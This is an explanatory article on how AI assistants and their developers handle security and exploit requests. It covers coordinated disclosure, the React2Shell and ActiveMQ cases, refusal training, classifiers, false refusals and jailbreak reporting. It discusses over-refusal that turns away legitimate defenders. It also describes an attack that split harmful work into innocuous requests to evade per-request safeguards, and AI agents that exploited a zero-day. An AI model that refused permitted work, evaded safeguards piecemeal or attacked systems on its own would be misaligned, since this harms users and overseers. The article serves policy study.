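# Dual-use norms for AI assistants that give security and offensive-capability information

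## Security knowledge that serves attack and defense

Dual-use norms for AI assistants govern how much an assistant helps people find, understand or use weaknesses in computer systems. Such help is dual-use because it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, the same explanation could help a hospital repair its servers or a criminal break into them. The companies that run the assistants, such as Anthropic with Claude and OpenAI with ChatGPT, write most of the norms themselves, drawing on customs that security researchers settled long before chatbots existed. Governments have recently begun to intervene.

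By late 2026 AI systems were finding serious flaws that people had overlooked for more than a decade. They had also taken part in attacks. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) describes a case in which AI agents used a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for medical images, to gain full control of a system.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that someone could use to break its security. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term more broadly to include weak procedures and weaknesses that can be triggered by accident, without an attacker. An exploit is code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. A proof of concept is a minimal exploit written to show that the vulnerability is real. It differs little from an exploit that a criminal could use, often only in what the code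 does once it is inside.

### One vulnerability from discovery to repair

React is a free software library that many websites use, partly in the visitor's browser and partly on the website's server. In late 2025 the researcher Lachlan Davidson found that some recent versions mishandled data arriving at the server. An attacker without a password could send a crafted message and make the server run any code they chose. The flaw soon became known as React2Shell.

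React2Shell was a zero-day while only Davidson knew of it. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the software's makers have no fix ready, usually because they do not know it exists. The name refers to the number of days they have had to prepare. The makers want to hear of a zero-day so that they can fix it. Spies and criminals want it because it works against every target that runs the software, including the careful ones. *VMware vCenter zero-day exploited for months before patch (CVE-2026-123890)* (Markovic, 2026) describes how a suspected Chinese espionage group used a flaw in vCenter, a program for managing virtual machines, for months before a patch came out.

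Davidson reported the flaw to Meta, where React began, on November 29 through a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. According to React's timeline (2025), Meta's security staff confirmed the flaw the next day, and a fix existed by December 1. The React team then spent two days with hosting companies and other software projects, testing the fix and putting temporary protections in place. These people needed to know a good deal about the flaw, since it is hard to block an attack without knowing what it looks like, but the public did not yet know about it. Security researchers use the term coordinated disclosure for reporting a vulnerability privately to those who can fix it and publishing it after a fix or a deadline.

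On December 3 the React team released a patch for React2Shell and announced the flaw, with a severity score of 10 out of 10. Far more people then wanted to know about it. Everyone who ran a React server needed to know whether the flaw affected them, and attackers wanted to learn how to use it before those servers' owners updated. The React team therefore held back the technical details, and Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, answered the question of how the attack worked with "We're giving people time to patch".

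Defenders did not get much time. A patch to open-source software is public, so an expert can compare the old and new code to see what changed. A genuine proof of concept for React2Shell was circulating about thirty hours after the announcement, and Davidson released others several hours later. CyberScoop's *Attacks pinned to critical React2Shell defect surge, surpass 50 confirmed victims* cites Amazon analysts who saw attempts by Chinese state-backed groups within hours. SecurityWeek dates the start of exploitation to roughly two days after the announcement, perhaps because the earliest attempts did not work.

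Within about a week, the security company Palo Alto Networks knew of more than 50 victim organizations. Some intruders wanted cryptocurrency or computing power to mine it, some were building botnets (networks of hijacked machines), and others worked for states. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), by Japan's incident-response center JPCERT/CC, describes a case in which several attackers used the flaw against the same victim within a short time. The damage included a defaced website.

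The security company Wiz estimated that half of the exposed systems still lacked the patch at that point. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) moved the deadline for federal agencies to install it from December 26 up to December 12. On December 31, the monitoring group Shadowserver still counted about 90,300 vulnerable systems, according to *RondoDox Botnet Exploits Critical React2Shell Flaw to Hijack IoT Devices*, a page on the news aggregator Briefly.

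React2Shell was unusually easy to exploit, but it is common for many systems to remain unpatched long after a fix is available. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43 in Verizon's annual study of breaches. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) notes that a newer CISA directive recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days.

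The company VulnCheck tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use and when the attacks start. Of the flaws with evidence of real attacks in the first half of 2026, 23.43% were attacked on or before the day they were publicly listed, down from 28.93% in 2025. For the rest, the first evidence of attack came later. Zero-day attacks are harder to notice, so the true share of early attacks is probably higher. Even so, much of the danger comes from publicly known flaws, and an AI assistant can help with those without discovering new ones.

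### Why defenders carry out attacks

A defender is anyone authorized to protect a system, including people who test it by attacking it. Large organizations often split the work between a red team, which attacks the organization's own systems, and a blue team, which tries to detect and stop the attack. A penetration test is an authorized attack that looks for a system's weaknesses. Under one definition in NIST's *penetration testing*, it often involves real attacks on real systems, "using the same tools and techniques used by actual attackers".

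Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made exploits, can serve both attack and defense. A tester with a Metasploit module for the React2Shell flaw can check a client's servers in an afternoon. Attackers can use the same module, and SecurityWeek reports that activity around the flaw surged after a Metasploit module came out.

Few organizations can patch everything at once, so defenders have to judge which flaws matter on which machines, and they can't do that from version numbers alone. With React2Shell, scanners flagged servers that ran vulnerable versions, but some hosting companies had built protections into the running software, and Davidson suspected that many of the resulting bug reports were false alarms. Fake proofs of concept were also spreading, which worked only against servers whose developers had deliberately exposed dangerous functions. A defender who tried one and saw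 it fail could wrongly conclude that the server was safe. A genuine exploit is a much better test, but attackers were looking for one too.

Fixes also need to be tested by attack. After the December patch, researchers trying to break it found two more flaws in the same part of React. Neither flaw let an attacker run code, and the patch still stopped the original attack. But the fix for one of the new flaws was incomplete, and further repairs followed into January 2026. React (2025) calls such discoveries "generally a sign of a healthy response cycle". CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel’s sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell* describes how Vercel, which maintains the React-based framework Next.js, offered a bounty for attacks on its own protections.

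An AI assistant can now do a large part of the work of finding software flaws. In early 2026, Naveen Sunkavally of the security company Horizon3.ai had Claude search the source code of Apache ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs. Sunkavally usually prompts Claude lightly and sets up a target on the network where it can validate its findings. In ten minutes, Claude pieced together a flaw that had been in the code for 13 years. Sunkavally told Infosecurity Magazine that the job would probably have taken a week by hand (*Claude Discovers Apache ActiveMQ Bug Hidden for 13 Years*). He says many of Claude's findings are not worth reporting. Testing them on a practice target is one way to identify those that are.

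The aftermath looked much like React2Shell's, but slower. Apache patched the flaw in late March. On April 9, Help Net Security's *Claude helps researcher dig up decade-old Apache ActiveMQ RCE vulnerability (CVE-2026-34197)* (2026) reported no sign of attacks. A week later, according to The Stack's *Apache ActiveMQ bug chain gives pre auth RCE is getting exploited*, CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, and on April 21 nearly 6,500 vulnerable servers were still reachable from the internet. On April 23, Apache warned in a notice in Openwall's *Apache ActiveMQ* (2026) that an attacker might get around the first fix, and users had to update again.

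A rule against testing attacks would have kept Sunkavally from confirming the suspicion. It would also have slowed an attacker with the same idea, since the code was public and the search took, in Sunkavally's words, "a couple of basic prompts".

### Where an AI provider can intervene

A provider can act on the model, its inputs and outputs, and its users' accounts.

Providers act on the model itself by training it to refuse. An AI system refuses when the model, or a filter around it, declines a request. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) write that developers usually draft a detailed policy, then train the model on examples derived from it, some written by people and some synthetic. The model can learn to refuse only part of a request, for example by explaining a flaw and suggesting a repair but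 declining to write the exploit. But it generalizes imperfectly from its examples, so it may decline a harmless request that resembles a forbidden one and answer a harmful request that resembles nothing in its training. Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model. This training is the only one of the provider's safeguards sure to be included in those files, and anyone who has them can alter that training.

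Classifiers are separate AI systems that label requests or answers and can block them. A classifier may check a question before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. The provider can replace the classifier without retraining the main model, and can choose how suspicious a message must look before the classifier blocks it. That makes a classifier easier to adjust than a trained refusal, though a simple one is cruder because it can only let a message through or stop it.

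An attacker can break a large task into small requests that each look innocent. Linder and colleagues point to GTG-1002, an attack in which many individually minor requests to an AI system added up to a serious offensive capability, and conclude that judging requests one at a time is necessary but not sufficient. A provider that monitors a customer's requests over time can notice the pattern and suspend the account, but by then the customer may already have received the help. Monitoring also has a drawback for honest customers, because the records under review may describe unrepaired weaknesses in their own systems.

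A provider has options between answering everyone and answering no one. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 essay from the AI security company Irregular, describes some of them, such as answering while watching how the account behaves, or answering after the user has proved who they are.

### Two errors that no rule removes

A provider can err by helping an attacker or by refusing a defender's legitimate request, which is called a false refusal. Irregular argues that any policy will produce both errors. The most obvious reason is that an attacker and a defender may type the same words. A request for a program that tests whether a server has React2Shell could come from the server's owner or from an attacker, and nothing in the technical content distinguishes them. Either could also state a legitimate purpose. Information about the user can reduce both kinds of error but cannot eliminate them, since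 an approved user can turn dishonest or lose a password.

Suppose a share *p* of the people who send a given request are attackers, and the rest are defenders. An answer does average harm *H* when it goes to an attacker and average good *B* when it goes to a defender. Answering does more good than harm when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pH*. If one sender in a hundred is an attacker, refusing makes sense only when the average harm is more than 99 times the average good.

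Nobody knows these numbers well, and *H* is the least certain. Linder and colleagues observe that an assistant's benefit is spread across many legitimate users, while a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of all damage. *H* is therefore an average over many cases of petty misuse and a few disasters, and careful people can disagree widely about its value. They can also disagree about how much of the harm attackers would have done anyway with a search engine and Metasploit.

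Developers face the same two errors in biology, but in different proportions. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Far more have a legitimate reason to ask about computer attacks, including professional testers, students, programmers and anyone who has to keep a server running. Attack techniques are also ordinary teaching material, and researchers routinely publish new ones. VulnCheck had seen nearly 100 public proofs of concept for the React2Shell vulnerability about a week after its announcement. A refusal therefore turns away more honest people than it would in biology, and often withholds less from dishonest ones. This argument is weaker for expert work that isn't already public, such as an exploit for a flaw that nobody else has found.

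Which security requests an AI assistant should answer depends on several disputed questions. One is whether disclosure norms apply to an AI system that finds a vulnerability in the same way they apply to a human researcher. Another is whether publishing an attack tool carries more risk than explaining one, adapting it or running it on request. A third is how much an assistant lets attackers do that they couldn't do before. Without settled answers, developers have had to decide which requests to answer and whether a stated purpose or a verified identity should change that decision. Defenders want to know how much refusals hinder their work, and governments want to know when they should overrule a developer's judgment.

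## Norms for disclosing vulnerabilities, and how they apply to AI systems

Anyone who finds a vulnerability has to decide whom to tell, how much and when. Security researchers argued over that decision for decades before AI systems began finding vulnerabilities. The rules they developed are the closest existing model for deciding what an AI assistant should reveal.

### Secrecy, full disclosure and coordinated disclosure

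Under secrecy, the details of a flaw stay with the finder and the vendor (the company or project that makes the software). Scott Culp of Microsoft made a well-known case for withholding attack details in a 2001 essay, *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, after worms such as Code Red and Nimda had spread across the internet. He argued that the worms' creators had worked from blueprints that security researchers published, and that administrators gained little from these blueprints because they could install a patch without knowing how the flaw worked. He did not object to announcing that a flaw existed.

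Full disclosure means publishing everything about a vulnerability to everyone, usually at once. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier defended it in a 2007 essay for the magazine CSO. He argued that insecure software mostly hurts its users, so a vendor has little reason to spend money fixing a flaw the public doesn't know about. He recalled that vendors used to ignore private reports, and that some threatened to sue researchers who went public, but that publication made flaws expensive to ignore. He also doubted that secrecy keeps flaws from attackers, who can find them independently, and argued that users who aren't told about a flaw can't judge their risk.

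In coordinated disclosure, researchers report a vulnerability privately, with the prospect of publishing it later. CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled vulnerability reports since 1988, said it aimed to balance the public's need to know against vendors' need for time to respond. Schneier thought vendors cooperate with this arrangement only because researchers can still publish.

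React2Shell offers some support to both sides. Attackers worked out the withheld details within about thirty hours, as Schneier would have expected. But some server owners used those hours to patch, and a full write-up on the first day would have taken away that chance.

### Deadlines

Private reports need a publication deadline, because without one the vendor can put off a fix indefinitely. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from October 9 of that year it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after receiving them, with or without a patch. Government Technology reported that it would continue to withhold exploits, which partly met the objection Culp published a year later. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline, but CERT/CC may publish earlier or later if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is especially serious or trivial, or if the fix requires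 changing an established standard.

From 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for serious flaws in widely used software, followed a "90+30" rule. The vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it met the deadline, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing details so that users could install the patch.

In July 2025 Project Zero said it would start naming the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details (Willis, 2025). The change addresses a delay that users don't see, since a chip maker may have a fix ready long before phone makers include it in their own updates. An early notice prompts phone makers to ask the chip maker for the fix. Willis acknowledged that early notice could also bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose flaws only they can fix.

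Project Zero changed its disclosure deadline because of AI. In November 2026, *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced that the team would publish 90 days after a report, whether or not the vendor had released a patch, and would drop the extra 30 days. Silvanovich argues that attackers with language models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details after a patch mostly creates a false sense of secrecy. Models have also made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw while the vendor is working on it.

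The first step is mild, and it keeps some flaws private for longer than the old rule did. A flaw patched on day 47 would have become public on day 77 under the old rule, but stays private until day 90 under the new one. The deadline then drops to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. For flaws that attackers are already using, Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows seven days. The team has granted five exceptions to its rules in 12 years, including for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors.

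Two international standards cover the vendor's side of vulnerability disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the steps from checking a report to releasing a fix. Neither standard sets a general deadline for publication.

### Whether disclosure speeds up patching

The case for deadlines assumes that publicity makes vendors release patches faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) tested this with records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a site that published vulnerabilities. The study compared how quickly vendors patched flaws that were public and flaws that were not, using a hazard model, which estimates the chance that an unpatched flaw will be patched at a given moment.

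Arora and colleagues found that disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. If a vendor's daily chance were 1%, the average wait would be 100 days. Raising the chance to 2.5% would cut the wait to 40 days. They also found that vendors reacted faster to severe flaws, that open-source projects patched faster than commercial vendors, and that vendors were slower with flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed.

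Patch times for publicly disclosed and privately reported flaws are hard to compare because people choose which flaws to publish. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, reanalyzes data from 2001 to 2003. Before any adjustment, publicly disclosed flaws took longer to patch. The blogger attributes this to finders, who tend to report dangerous flaws privately, and to vendors, who fix those flaws first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blogger concluded that privately reported flaws took about 35% longer to patch on average. The gap was about 90% for minor flaws and 13% for severe ones.

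That reanalysis supports Arora and colleagues less than it appears to. The blogger's model explained little of the variation, and revising it changed the average from 35% to 63%. A positive effect in this kind of model also means *faster* patching, but the post reports the positive effect for private reports, so the blogger either mislabeled a variable or got the conclusion backwards.

The original study remains the better evidence, though it describes vendors from more than twenty years ago. It measures when a patch came out but not how many users installed it or how many attackers learned of the flaw from the same announcement, so a faster patch does not by itself show that disclosure made anyone safer.

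### When a model finds the flaw

OpenAI and Anthropic both use their models to search other people's software for flaws, and both have published rules for reporting those flaws. The companies drew nearly opposite conclusions from the same development.

Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), reports start out private, and a security engineer reviews each one that an automated system produces. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent and does not commit to a deadline. It reserves the right to publish without consent in several circumstances, such as when attackers are using the flaw or the vendor has not acted diligently. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that OpenAI left the timeline open because it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix.

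Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that the company's 90-day disclosure deadline would fall to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with reports made on January 1, 2027. Anthropic expects AI to make fixes faster. It argues that the 90-day deadline was based on two assumptions that no longer hold: that repairs happen at human speed, and that anyone else is unlikely to find the same bug. The company says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no figures in the announcement.

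Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a maintainer (someone who looks after an open-source project) can get 14 days beyond the usual deadline if a fix is under way, and Anthropic may allow longer for unusually complex repairs. A human researcher generally confirms each finding before Anthropic reports it. Anthropic labels reports that began with AI and includes a suggested patch where it can. If nobody answers within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

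| | Flaw without a patch | Details after a patch | Flaw under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days after the report | Same date | May publish earlier |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from February 2027; 30 from January 2028 | Same date | 7 days |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days (high or critical) or 45 (others) | Generally 30 days after the patch | 7 days |
| OpenAI | No fixed deadline | Usually with the vendor's consent | May publish without consent |

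Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about what to do once a patch exists. Anthropic still waits, though for 30 days instead of 45, because full technical details would help attackers target users who have not updated. Silvanovich considers that wait pointless against an attacker who can work out the flaw from the patch. Who is right depends on how many attackers can do that. React2Shell's attackers could, but that flaw was unusually easy to exploit, and a write-up still saves less capable attackers some work.

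*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives OpenAI's most detailed example of its own disclosure process. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work, to look for flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could use together. OpenAI's researchers confirmed them and reported them privately to Google. Google fixed the high-severity flaw now listed in a public catalog of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-15903. OpenAI described the flaw publicly in August 2026, after the fix.

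That sequence would have looked normal if a person had found the flaws. But Google has a large security staff and can itself update Chrome on most users' machines. Few other projects have both advantages, and most of the flaws that models now find will arrive in batches larger than two.

### More flaws than maintainers can fix

In the same announcement, OpenAI mentioned more than 400 vulnerabilities in the kernel (the core) of a popular operating system. It didn't name the system and was still working with maintainers to fix the vulnerabilities.

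Anthropic has reported larger numbers. According to its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), Claude models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software by November 2, 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports and, to Anthropic's knowledge, had patched 629 of the reported flaws, or about one in eight.

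The 94% confirmation rate applies only to the findings that the firms examined. Anthropic sends the most serious ones first, so the other 31,590 may contain many more false alarms. Of the reports that reached maintainers, 3,225 came directly from Anthropic without the outside check. The share that maintainers have fixed should rise, because patches lag behind reports. Still, both ends of the process are short of people. Anthropic says human review limits its pace, and the firms had confirmed thousands of flaws that had not yet gone to maintainers.

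In June 2026, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck counted 23,019 possible flaws found by Anthropic's models, of which 1,596 had been reported to maintainers (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). Garrity estimated that clearing the backlog at that pace would take about 2.4 years. By early November, Anthropic had sent about 3,500 more reports, but its models had found about 14,900 more possible flaws. The number of unreported possible flaws therefore grew from about 21,400 to about 32,900.

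Garrity also noticed that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without publication and that 168 more would reach it within a month, and asked whether the company would follow its own policy. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue and gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days before publication.

A deadline for each report doesn't account for how many reports arrive together. If a project can fix ten flaws a month and receives a hundred with a 30-day deadline, ninety become public without a patch. Anthropic tries to avoid this by agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch. But while a flaw waits in Anthropic's queue, the maintainer can't fix it and somebody else's model might find it. Garrity saw signs of this already happening in some patches that predated Anthropic's reports, and in an OpenSSL flaw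 that the security company AISLE had found and helped fix well before Anthropic reported it.

Silvanovich reports two further warnings that vendors gave Project Zero about short deadlines. Vendors might fix bugs that have a deadline before worse bugs that don't, and they might stop trying if they have no hope of meeting the deadline. Project Zero is shortening its deadline in steps partly for these reasons.

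Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws in its queue. In November it had 7,349 entries, each a hash of one finding. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and publishing it lets Anthropic prove later that it already had the text, without revealing the text now. The ledger makes the company easier to hold to account, but it doesn't help defenders, because it hides the project's name until the disclosure window closes, whereas Project Zero's early notices name the product.

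In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). One clause told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days, in consultation with the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and others. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to keep participants from scanning the same software twice, find and confirm flaws, decide which to fix first, and help distribute the patches.

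The White House had launched the clearinghouse by mid-July, under the name Gold Eagle. Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist who helped write the two ISO standards, responded with a post titled *Gold Eagle: All that Glitters is Not Patched*. Shared scanning and a common order of priority would help a maintainer who now gets the same bug from three companies, but they would not give that maintainer more time to fix it. The order's language on grants directs officials to look for money to develop AI that *detects* vulnerabilities. A central list of unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to steal. The NSA, which participates in the clearinghouse, both defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and the clause has no rule on whether an agency may keep a flaw for its own use.

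### When a user asks about a known flaw

Most people who ask an assistant about a vulnerability are asking about one that is already public. A disclosure deadline no longer applies to such a flaw, but the time since publication still matters because users install patches gradually.

Irregular suggests that a reasonable policy for AI assistants might refuse to write exploits for flaws that have just become public but write them for older flaws that most systems should have patched. Security people call a recently published flaw with a patch a 1-day or n-day, to distinguish it from a zero-day. Under this policy, an assistant could still explain a new flaw and help a server's owner check whether it applies and install the patch.

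The reasoning resembles that behind Project Zero's old 30-day wait. An exploit does the most damage while many systems remain open to it, so a delay of a few weeks should prevent some attacks and inconvenience legitimate users only slightly. Anthropic uses a similar idea when it grades jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program. Anthropic explains that a model that found the flaw in December 2021 would have given attackers something new, but finding it today gives them nothing because every scanner already detects it.

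But the first weeks are also when defenders most need a working exploit to test with, as the fake proofs of concept for React2Shell showed. Refusing to write one is most useful before a working exploit is public. Once dozens are circulating, as they were within about a week for React2Shell, refusing mainly inconveniences people who prefer to ask an assistant. A better rule might therefore depend on both the flaw's age and whether a reliable exploit is public.

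The age of a flaw is also only a rough guide to how many people have patched it. Many systems were still open to React2Shell weeks after its patch was released, and some industrial equipment stays unpatched for years. The relevant date is when the flaw was published, since the ActiveMQ flaw that Claude found was 13 years old and nobody had had a chance to fix it.

An assistant also needs the current date. A model's training data end months before people use it, so it may have no information about a flaw disclosed last week unless it can check a current list. Even with that list, the user may not identify the flaw they are asking about. Irregular's proposal works best when someone names a new vulnerability and asks for an exploit.

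### When someone finds a weakness in the AI system

Developers also receive reports about their own products. Some concern ordinary software flaws, such as a bug that exposes customers' files, and the usual disclosure rules fit those well. The rules fit jailbreaks less well, and developers have set up separate ways to report some of them.

Anthropic takes reports of possible Claude Fable 5 jailbreaks for cyberattacks through HackerOne, a bug bounty company. A separate form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page is for universal jailbreaks that produce information about biological threats. A universal jailbreak works consistently across many harmful questions. OpenAI has a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities, such as text planted by an attacker that takes over someone else's AI agent. SecurityWeek reports that the program pays up to $7,500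 for serious problems that a researcher can reproduce reliably. According to SecurityBrief UK, it excludes some general ways around OpenAI's content rules.

Engineers usually fix a software flaw by finding and correcting a mistake in the code. The correction may be incomplete, as React's and ActiveMQ's were, but engineers can identify the faulty lines and test the new ones. A jailbreak often can't be traced to a faulty line because it exploits abilities the model needs for other purposes, such as following unusual instructions or continuing a story, and the same trick can be worded in countless ways. Anthropic acknowledges that some jailbreaks may exploit "a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch".

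A developer can often respond faster by adjusting a classifier. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Widening the margin may stop a jailbreak, but it also produces more false refusals. A good software patch, by contrast, rarely leaves the program worse for honest users.

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every user at once, while a software vendor often has to wait for users to install a patch. Developers of open-weight models don't have this advantage, since they can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

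Publishing a jailbreak doesn't help users of a hosted model protect themselves the way publishing a software flaw does, because they have nothing to install. It can still warn other developers whose models share the weakness, and it puts pressure on the model's developer. Developers keep considerable control over that pressure. In its bug bounty terms, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to reveal nothing to anyone until it gives written permission. It also refers them to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. When Anthropic reports a flaw in somebody else's software, it sets the disclosure date itself.

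Outsiders may also have trouble following what became of a report. OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but not to problems on its own servers, where its hosted models run. It keeps reports confidential until it has fixed or sufficiently reduced the problem, then agrees on a disclosure date with the researcher.

### Private answers

Disclosure rules govern publication, which happens once and reaches the vendor and system owners as well as attackers. An assistant's answer reaches only the person who asked.

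When a researcher publishes an exploit, it helps attackers, but every defender who follows the news also knows to act quickly, and the vendor knows that customers are watching. If an AI assistant writes the same exploit in a private conversation, the person who asked gains whatever an attacker could gain from it, and the target's owner gets no warning. The private answer lacks the main benefit of full disclosure, so Schneier's argument for openness does little to justify answering such a request. Culp's argument for holding back doesn't fully apply either, because a private answer to an honest administrator gives no attacker a blueprint.

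CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the process as repeatedly asking "what should I do with this information?" and "who else should I ..." A human finder can act on the second question, but an assistant that finds a flaw in a customer's code generally leaves it to the customer. Disclosure then depends on who the customer is. Naveen Sunkavally, who used Claude to find the ActiveMQ flaw, reported it to Apache, whereas a criminal who ran the same search would have kept it secret.

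A provider could in principle notify vendors of the flaws its assistant finds for customers. But customers would have reason to object, since their code and its weaknesses are often confidential, and maintainers who already struggle with reviewed reports would receive unreviewed ones too. OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosure policies avoid these problems by covering only flaws that the companies discover themselves. If ten customers used an assistant to find the same flaw in a public library in one week, the provider's records would contain good evidence that the flaw is easy to find, but neither policy would require the company to tell the library's maintainers.

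## Releasing a tool compared with explaining, adapting or running it

A published attack tool is more dangerous than an AI assistant's private answer in that it reaches everyone who can download it, not just one person. But many people who download an attack tool can't use it well, and an assistant can supply the skill they lack. Security researchers were arguing about attack tools long before assistants existed, and their dispute offers some evidence on how much harm a tool causes by itself.

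### The dispute over published attack tools

An offensive security tool is a program that helps someone break into a system or get around its protections. Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits, is open source, so anyone can read, copy and change it. Cobalt Strike is a commercial product that the security company Fortra licenses to red teams, who use it to imitate an intruder already inside a system. Its Beacon program runs on the compromised machine and gives the red team remote control, while the defending blue team tries to detect it.

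Virus Bulletin's *VB2020 presentation & paper* (2020) describes a security community split over whether to publish such tools. Supporters say that published tools help new researchers learn and help defenders prepare for new techniques and test their own systems. Without published tools, only organizations that could afford to write their own attack software could run a realistic test. A public exploit also puts pressure on people who are slow to patch, because a manager can't easily dismiss a flaw as theoretical after a tester has used it to reach the payroll records. Schneier made much the same argument for publishing the flaws themselves.

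Critics say that publishing attack tools spares attackers research and development. Litvak (2020) writes in *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware* that unskilled attackers use public tools they couldn't build themselves, while advanced groups, including government-backed ones, use them to free up resources for other work. Intezer, the security company where Litvak worked, reviewed thousands of reports on attackers dating back to 2015 and found that references to open-source attack tools were rising steadily. Some of that rise may only reflect analysts getting better at recognizing the tools.

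Publishing a tool helps defenders recognize attacks that use it. An attacker who uses a well-known tool saves effort but runs code that defenders have already studied. To detect malware that borrows from public projects, Litvak recommends YARA rules, which are patterns that identify known pieces of code.

Cobalt Strike is a legitimate tool that criminals have used heavily. In 2021 attackers used an unauthorized copy in a ransomware attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive. According to Microsoft, they hijacked more than 80% of its IT system before demanding a ransom. Microsoft also says that hackers used unauthorized copies to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices in two years. Some of those attacks would presumably have happened with another tool if Cobalt Strike had not been available.

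Licensing had not kept Cobalt Strike away from criminals, who benefited from its training material as well as the tool itself. Britain's National Crime Agency says they had been downloading pirated copies since the mid-2010s. It adds that they needed little skill or money, partly because the legal product comes with free training guides and videos.

### The campaign against unauthorized copies

In March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organizations share security information, to pursue the servers that criminals used to control their copies of Beacon. The National Crime Agency led a parallel international operation that ended with a week of takedowns in June 2024. Police and companies targeted 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and had taken down 593 by the end of the week.

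The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports the company's claim that the number of unauthorized copies in use fell by 80% in two years. Fortra also says that the partners seized more than 200 domain names, and that the average time between detecting a malicious server and taking it down fell to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

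Fortra has an obvious interest in reporting success, but other evidence supports its account. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), which draws on the company's investigations of break-ins, reports that Beacon was the fourth most common malware its staff saw in 2025, after five years as the most common. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Beacon appeared in more than a quarter of investigations in 2021 and 2% in 2025. Those figures don't show how much of the fall came after the court order, or how many attackers switched to other tools.

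Attackers still use Cobalt Strike. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) lists it among the ten malware families most often submitted for analysis. The same report describes a campaign, StrikeShark, that combined Cobalt Strike with 13 vulnerabilities, some of them years old.

The crackdown relied on Beacons communicating with servers on the internet. Investigators can find such a server and ask its host to shut it down. Someone who learns a technique from an explanation, or runs an AI model on their own computer, has no such server.

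### When publication favors attackers

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020) explained when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. They focused on AI research, where they thought people had borrowed computer security's case for openness without checking that it fit.

The balance depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can understand and apply it. It also depends on how many more people would start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

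Publishing a software flaw often does well by these criteria. Someone else may find the flaw anyway, a fix is usually possible, and a vendor can send it to millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosure often favors defense in computer security, but they warn against assuming the same for AI research, because some of its harms can't be patched. For example, people can't install an update that protects them from convincing forgeries.

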